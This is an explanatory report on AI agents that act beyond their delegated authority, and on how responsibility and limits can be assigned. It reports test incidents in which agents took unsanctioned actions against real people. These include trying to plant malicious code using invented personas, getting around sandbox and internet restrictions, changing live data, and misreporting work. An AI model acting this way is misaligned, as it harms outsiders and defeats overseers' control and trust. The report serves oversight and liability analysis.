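The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published two sets of results, the first of which came from an accident. In July 2026, it ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking requests. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

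AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). AISI found none in the other 44 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says it was narrowly avoided in several cases. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and ended every run within an hour of the alert.

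Some of the prompts contained a mistake that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need that instruction.

The second test was fully simulated and involved no real people. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. The technology site The Next Web reported rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, again with the cyber classifiers off.

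In another simulation, Astra did better than Sol. Socket, a company that sells software security, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks, or about one per 1,600, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's flagged actions included reading Slack messages with a login credential it had found and turning off the requirement to approve each action. So the same model can look much worse or somewhat better than its predecessor, depending on the test.

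None of these figures measures how often agents exceed their authority in ordinary use. The AISI tests asked agents to hack, so attacking the wrong target was close to what they had been told to do. Booking a hotel or tidying a spreadsheet gives an agent much less reason to attack anyone.

The missing safeguards also matter. When OpenAI tested how readily a model would compromise its surroundings during ExploitGym tasks, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold once the model had the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses. Impossible tasks raise the rate. Before the Hugging Face attack, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

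AISI's 10 runs were not independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public for others, and later agents found and used them. Much of the count therefore stems from what that one agent left, and a repeat of the test could easily produce two such runs or 30.

Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is also a poor guide to how often agents exceed their authority in general. The total covers cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the six breaches depended on a mistake in the setup of one supplier's test environment.

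The test results aren't a safe upper limit, because ordinary users give agents real passwords and live data, and few of them have a security team watching. Even a very low rate could add up. If agents carried out ten million tasks a day and seriously overstepped in one of every 100,000, there would be 100 serious incidents a day.

### What went wrong in each case?

Most of these cases had more than one cause.

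| Case | Were permissions set wrongly? | Did the agent pursue its goal past a limit it could recognise? | Did it disobey an explicit instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GitHub post | No. The sandbox was meant to block outside access. | Yes | Yes. It was told to post only to Slack. |
| Hugging Face | No. The agents got around the restrictions. | Yes | Yes. It was told to use one specified weakness. |
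| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Yes. The internet was open by mistake. | Yes, once it knew the target was real. | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Yes | Arguably. It dismissed its own correct suspicion. | No |
| Anthropic, research model | Yes | Only briefly | No |
| AISI's challenge | Partly. The access was deliberate but wider than the task needed. | Probably, though AISI is unsure what the agents believed. | No |
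| Replit | Yes. The agent could change live data. | Unclear | Yes |

Wrong permissions are the easiest of these to fix. Separating Replit's databases protects live data whether or not the agent follows instructions, and closing the internet connection would have prevented all three of Anthropic's incidents.

The two OpenAI cases are more worrying, because the limits were in place and the agents found ways around them. Stronger barriers will help, but a more capable agent may find weaknesses in those too. According to CyberScoop's coverage of the technical report, OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

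An explicit instruction failed in three of the cases, but incident reports leave out the times when an agent did as it was told, so these failures don't show that instructions are useless. In the tests of blocked routes described in the previous section, a written rule stopped two of the three models from getting around a file's protection. A rule can therefore prevent a misunderstanding, but a live database also needs other safeguards.

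### Did the laboratories delegate less afterwards?

OpenAI encrypted the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and withdrew it from use. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to safety and security work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. Anthropic's incidents also led to a temporary halt in training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a short AI-generated summary.

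The Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI again paused training and other tool use for its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got past an internet restriction. Reuters then relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

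Shelving a model is stronger evidence of caution than pausing a training run, because the company gives up a product it could have sold. It also suggests that OpenAI now treats staying within authorized limits as a condition of release. But the pauses came after the agents had overstepped, and in the longer term the company plans to keep delegating under closer automated supervision. When models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or testing, OpenAI now requires that their reasoning be monitored. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

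AISI staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be the default in these hacking tests. AISI is also adding monitoring that can block actions during a run. On 1 October it published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

Companies that use agents could adopt several of these measures without a laboratory's resources. They could list the systems an agent may use and remove its access to the rest. They could also make "I can't do this within the rules" an acceptable answer, since agents in several of these cases exceeded their authority when they were stuck.

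Closer monitoring can interrupt useful work with false alarms. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt less. Alerts also achieve little unless someone acts on them. The staff who investigated the June alert correctly identified the test and the message board but let the run continue. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

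## Who answers for a delegated agent, and how can its authority be limited?

An AI agent has no money to pay damages and nobody can sue it, so a person or company has to answer for what it does. US law generally holds users to the purchases and agreements their agents make, but it has not settled who is responsible for most other kinds of harm. The penalties that discourage human agents from misbehaving have no effect on software, so users have to rely more on limits set beforehand.

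### Why do the usual remedies fail?

Economists call the difficulty of getting someone else to act in your interest the principal-agent problem. Suppose the wholesaler from the earlier section on spending employs a person to buy its packaging. He may accept the first quote because comparing ten is tedious, and the owner can't see how hard he looked (hidden action). He may also know of a cheaper supplier and not mention it (hidden information). The owner's instructions are also incomplete, because she can't foresee every situation, such as the usual boxes going out of production.

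In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the costs of delegation into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring the agent, the agent spends money on assuring the principal of his good conduct, and some loss remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would be best for the principal. Because monitoring and assurance cost money, a sensible principal accepts some of the remaining loss.

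A human buyer cuts corners to go home early. Software has no such motive, but delegating to it raises the same three difficulties. The first is hidden action, as when an agent reports updating a file it never touched. The second is hidden information, as when an agent guesses without mentioning its uncertainty. The third is incomplete instructions, as with the agent that deleted a company's live passwords while tidying a folder.

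The owner could give a human buyer a share of whatever he saves, but an AI agent has no use for money. The nearest equivalent is the reward that developers use in training, which the owner doesn't control. Training on measurable results also seems to encourage specification gaming. This resembles a problem with pay that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom identified in 1991, when they showed that paying people for the measurable part of a job can draw their effort away from the rest.

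Dismissal doesn't deter software either, because an agent has no career or reputation to protect. The wholesaler can switch its agent off to prevent further damage, and the threat of losing customers may still influence the company that developed it. A lawsuit likewise has to name a person or company as the defendant.

Monitoring and testing carry over better to AI agents. A principal can log everything an agent does and test it on a thousand simulated purchases before giving it a real one, which is more testing than a human job applicant would accept. But the legal scholar Noam Kolt warns in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that monitoring may not be enough when agents act very quickly and people can't interpret their decisions. Logs can also be wrong, as the false outputs in the Hugging Face case showed.

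Limits on authority are the most dependable remedy because they don't rely on the agent's motives. A £500 limit on a payment card blocks a £600 order whether the agent was careless, confused or following a fraudster's instructions.

### Is a user bound by what her agent agrees to?

Users are usually bound by the contracts their agents make. The main US rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did, so a user can't escape a purchase just because she never saw it.

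Section 14 establishes only that a contract can exist. A separate section attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official commentary treats an electronic agent as a tool whose user is generally responsible for the results. The drafters had simple programs in mind but foresaw that AI might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

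The law on human agents gives the principal more protection. If the wholesaler's buyer orders £50,000 of office furniture without authority, the company may be able to refuse to pay, unless its own conduct led the seller to think he had authority or it later accepted the order. The seller could then pursue the buyer. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as legal agents. If an AI agent orders the furniture, the seller can pursue only the wholesaler and perhaps the developer.

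The law is less clear on whether a user must honour a purchase that her agent made against her explicit instructions. The seller usually can't see those instructions, so making it bear the loss would seem unfair. The user would have a better case if the seller had reason to know of the mistake, for example if the agent ordered 40 sofas for a one-bedroom flat. UETA lets people undo some errors they make when dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to correct the error. This rule helps someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website, but it doesn't clearly cover an error made by the user's own agent.

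A company can also be responsible for what its system tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada's policy, on another page of its website, didn't allow this. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had been negligent and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

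The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave information, but the reasoning extends naturally to a system that issues the refund itself, since the customer has even more reason to think the company is behind it.

### Who acts when an agent uses a website?

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the assistant did this without identifying itself and in breach of Amazon's terms. Amazon brought the case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

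In March 2026, a district judge found that Amazon was likely to win because permission from users did not count as permission from Amazon. She granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, but temporary stays kept it from taking effect, according to Ballard Spahr (2026), a law firm.

The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated the injunction on 4 August. It reasoned that the federal law concerns access by a person and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so it was the user who had accessed Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's help. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

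Much of the ruling depended on how the assistant worked. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant took screenshots on the user's own computer and sent them to Perplexity, whose servers sent back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. If they had, or if Perplexity had exercised more control over the assistant, the court might have ruled differently.

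This makes the ruling a poor general guide to responsibility. Two agents could offer the same service and give their users the same control, but one developer might be liable for unauthorised access and the other not, because of where the software runs. The court said it was not creating a new legal regime for agents, and it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence). ZwillGen, another law firm, concludes only that building and instructing an agent doesn't automatically make a developer responsible for what it does.

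The decision also leaves users at legal risk. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the judges were concerned Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminally liable for using agents. But a footnote preserved Amazon's ability to control access through its terms of service. Commenting on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users instead. He sees a conflict because people can't research the terms of every site they visit, but Amazon had made its objection to these agents very clear.

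Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the August ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then changed its approach. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. It had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, for violating the conditions that Amazon's customers accept. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law, not hacking law.

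At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim would avoid the obstacle Amazon met on appeal, because employees are people. On 1 December the judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The case remains undecided.

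### Does European law require human oversight?

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

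An "approve" button might not meet this standard if the person clicking it can't tell what she is approving. But the Act has not yet been tested on this point, and most shopping agents would probably fall outside the high-risk category.

The rules also do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for systems in listed fields such as hiring, and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An amending law moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

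### What remains unsettled?

Responsibility is hardest to assign when an agent harms someone who never dealt with it. Suppose a user asks an agent to collect prices from suppliers' websites, and it knocks one site offline. The supplier could blame the user for giving the agent the job, the company that runs the agent for not setting a limit, or the developer of the underlying model for how the model behaved.

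Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they weren't at fault or that the harm was unforeseeable, and the law doesn't specify which of them should pay.

In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and destroyed data, but not purely financial losses, such as when an agent buys a traveller the wrong plane ticket.

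A common argument in law and economics is that responsibility should rest with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A developer can correct a fault for every customer at once, so this argument favours holding it responsible for defects in the model. But only the user knows that a folder contains the sole copy of her accounts, and she would have less reason to protect it if she bore none of the loss. Sharing responsibility therefore makes sense, though it makes lawsuits slower and more expensive.

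Assigning responsibility becomes harder still when agents deal with other organisations' agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. One organisation may govern all the agents, several may share a set of rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. The wholesaler can shut down its own agents in any of these settings. But if a supplier's agent misleads them, the wholesaler can't inspect or correct that agent, and on the open internet it may not even know whose agent it was.

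### Does a goal show what the principal wanted?

Courts and companies may try to assign responsibility based on what the principal asked for. Experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) suggest that a broad goal can be poor evidence of what the principal asked for.

The paper, published in *Nature*, reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the main task, people saw die rolls and reported them for money. Higher numbers paid more, so they could earn extra by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others delegated the reporting to a machine by writing the rule it would follow (such as "if the roll is 3, report 3"), choosing examples for it to learn from, or setting a dial between maximising accuracy and maximising profit.

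About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, and around 75% when they had to write the rule. Only 12–16% were honest when they set a goal with the dial. Cheating rose whether people had to delegate or chose to.

To cheat by writing a rule, a participant had to specify the lie, for example by telling the machine to report a 6 whenever the roll was 3. With the dial, she could set the machine to seek more profit without specifying any lie, which seems to have made her more comfortable with being dishonest.

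Other explanations are possible. Writing rules takes more effort than turning a dial, and some participants may have thought any dial setting was acceptable because the experimenters offered it. The stakes were also small. A manager who could go to prison for falsifying sales figures might be more careful, although she would also have more reason to want deniability.

The researchers also had participants delegate in ordinary language to large language models and to other people. Participants did not consistently ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to, but the machines were far more likely to follow fully dishonest instructions. Safeguards, especially explicit instructions not to cheat in the task at hand, reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. The models are now old, so their compliance rates may not apply to current agents, though the finding about how people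 set goals doesn't depend on the model in the same way.

These results show a problem with holding an agent to its principal's "stated intent". A sales manager who tells an agent to "hit the quota whatever it takes" can later say that she never asked for invented sales, and point to her instruction as evidence. Stated intent can also be broader than what someone wants, as with the student who told OpenClaw to send an email but still expected to review it first.

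One response is to require the principal to specify which means are acceptable. A manager asked whether the agent may count unconfirmed orders would have to authorise the misconduct openly or forbid it. Courts could also consider what she knew about the agent and whether she kept using it after seeing suspicious results. No list of rules can cover everything, so a principal should still be responsible for harm she could reasonably have foreseen.

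### What would a bounded delegation include?

A bounded delegation gives an agent a goal and explicit limits on how it may pursue that goal. The wholesaler might use one to have an AI agent buy its packaging.

| Item | The wholesaler's terms |
|---|---|
| Goal | Keep two to six weeks' supply of three box sizes in stock at the lowest delivered price, without misleading suppliers. |
| Scope | Read stock levels and past packaging orders. Order from four named suppliers. No access to payroll or customer records. |
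| Budget | At most £500 per order and £2,000 per month, including delivery. |
| Duration | 90 days, after which access expires unless someone renews it. |
| Escalation | Ask the head of accounts if prices rise by more than 10%, a size is unavailable, or a supplier changes its terms or bank details. If she doesn't reply, don't order. |
| Sub-agents | One may compare prices with read-only access. None may place orders. |
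| Record | Log quotes, orders, reasons and questions where the agent can't edit them. |
| Revocation | The owner or the head of accounts can cancel all access immediately. A person takes over any open orders. |

The goal includes a stopping point as well as a target. Without the upper limit of six weeks' supply, an agent told to find the lowest price could fill the warehouse to earn a bulk discount.

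*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides the scope of an agent's authority into the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. The wholesaler might let its agent use past orders to predict demand but not to judge which employee wastes the most packaging.

The budget needs a total as well as a limit per order, or the agent could spend £5,000 in ten orders without breaking the rules. The total also has to cover every sub-agent. If the agent could create five sub-agents with £2,000 each, the real limit would be at least £10,000.

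An escalation rule has to specify who decides and what happens if that person doesn't respond. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) gives the example of an email-writing agent whose rule specifies what kind of response it needs, from whom, when and through which channel. A language model judges whether the "when" has been met. This is more flexible than a fixed rule, but the model could misjudge the situation, and the request would never be sent. A fixed rule is safer for anything software can check exactly, such as a change in a supplier's bank details.

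Cheng and colleagues also recommend recording the agent's objectives, constraints and permissions before it starts. If something goes wrong, the wholesaler can then compare what the agent did with the record of what it was allowed to do at the time.

Revoking an agent's authority has to cover every login and sub-agent, because the abandoned pilots described earlier often left working credentials behind. The wholesaler still has to pay for any boxes the agent has already ordered, or persuade the supplier to cancel the order.

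Suppose the stock of medium boxes falls to ten days' supply. One supplier quotes £495 including delivery, and another quotes £430 but asks for payment to a new bank account. Because the account is new, the agent has to escalate the cheaper offer to the head of accounts, who phones the supplier, learns that its bank details haven't changed, and discovers an attempted fraud. The agent then buys the boxes for £495.

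The limits would not prevent all agency loss. The agent could still buy flimsy boxes for £430 from an approved supplier. The wholesaler could set a minimum strength for the boxes, but it would have to anticipate the problem.

Some of the terms are also easier for the wholesaler to enforce than others. Its bank can refuse an order above £500, and its computer systems can block the payroll files or end access after 90 days. But the wholesaler relies on the agent itself to avoid misleading suppliers and to notice when it should ask a question. The wholesaler should therefore enforce the most important limits through systems the agent can't override.

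### How do current proposals enforce these limits?

The Google DeepMind framework by Tomašev and colleagues, introduced in the first section, covers the whole process of delegation, including how to choose an agent and how to respond if it fails. It suggests dividing a job until someone can verify the result of each part. The wholesaler could check whether 400 boxes arrived at the agreed price, but not whether the agent "negotiated well", and would have to divide that part further or define it more precisely. The framework also requires each agent in a chain to pass on no more authority than necessary. It is the broadest of these proposals but the furthest from a working product. Many worthwhile jobs also have parts that are hard to verify.

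South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, address the narrower problem of how a website can verify who sent an agent and what the agent may do. They propose extending the systems that already let people log in to one website with an account from another. The agent would carry three digital credentials: one identifying the user, one identifying the agent, and one, signed on the user's behalf, stating what she has authorised. A supplier could then check that the wholesaler's agent is authorised to place orders before accepting one.

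This would address one of Amazon's complaints, that Muse doesn't identify itself. But it wouldn't resolve the dispute, because Amazon wants to decide whether agents can use its store at all, and an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. The *Delegation Rights* proposal deals with that conflict by giving account holders a right to use such software.

Payment mandates apply a similar idea to purchases. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a mandate is a digitally signed record of what a user has authorised. If the user is present for the purchase, she signs the final basket, with its items and price. If she isn't, she signs her conditions in advance, such as a maximum price and a deadline, and the agent can buy when an offer meets them.

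A signed basket is strong evidence that she agreed to that purchase. Signed conditions are weaker evidence, because the agent still decides which products satisfy them. If she asks for "a quiet hotel near the conference" for under €300, her signature can prove that she set the price limit, but not that the hotel is quiet. If she signs without reading, her signature is as weak as any other careless approval.

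These proposals work best together. The wholesaler could use the DeepMind framework to design the job, credentials to show suppliers what its agent may do, and mandates to authorise the payments. Cheng and colleagues add a framework for running the agent day to day, with logs, approval rules and gradually increasing autonomy, but they illustrate it with an example and don't test it. There isn't yet strong evidence that any of the four reduces losses in ordinary use.

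### When is it worth paying someone to check?

Even with good limits, a principal has to decide which actions a person should review. Ignoring other benefits, review pays for itself when

*catch rate × chance of an error × loss from the error > cost of review.*

Suppose 1% of an agent's purchases contain an error that would cost $1,000, and reviewing a purchase costs $2. The expected loss is $10 per purchase, so a reviewer who catches every error saves $10 for $2. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, saves $1.36, which is less than the review costs. She would have to catch 20% to break even.

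The 13.6% figure comes from coding commands, and people may do better with purchases they understand. If they matched the 59.6% that Yan's participants achieved on everyday tasks, review would save $5.96. The wholesaler could therefore gain more by making each request clearer than by adding more requests.

The calculation changes if an automated check comes first. If the check stops 89% of the errors, as in Anthropic's experiment, the expected loss falls from $10 to $1.10 per purchase, and even a perfect review isn't worth $2. But if an error would cost $100,000, the expected loss after the check is $110. Anthropic's testers caught about 5% of the commands that the check missed, and a reviewer with that catch rate would save $5.50 per purchase, which is more than $2.

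Averages can mislead when a single error could ruin the principal. The wholesaler might reasonably pay to review a contract that could bankrupt it, even if the review costs more than it is expected to save. The formula also leaves out the cost of refusing good purchases and the value of what the wholesaler learns from a review. An AI agent may repeat the same error in every similar purchase, so catching it once could let the wholesaler correct the agent's instructions and prevent many more.

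The party that pays for the review may also not bear the loss. If a shopping company runs the agent and its customers bear the losses from errors, the company saves $2 per purchase by skipping a review that would have saved the customer $5.96. Making the company liable for those errors would give it a reason to pay for the review.
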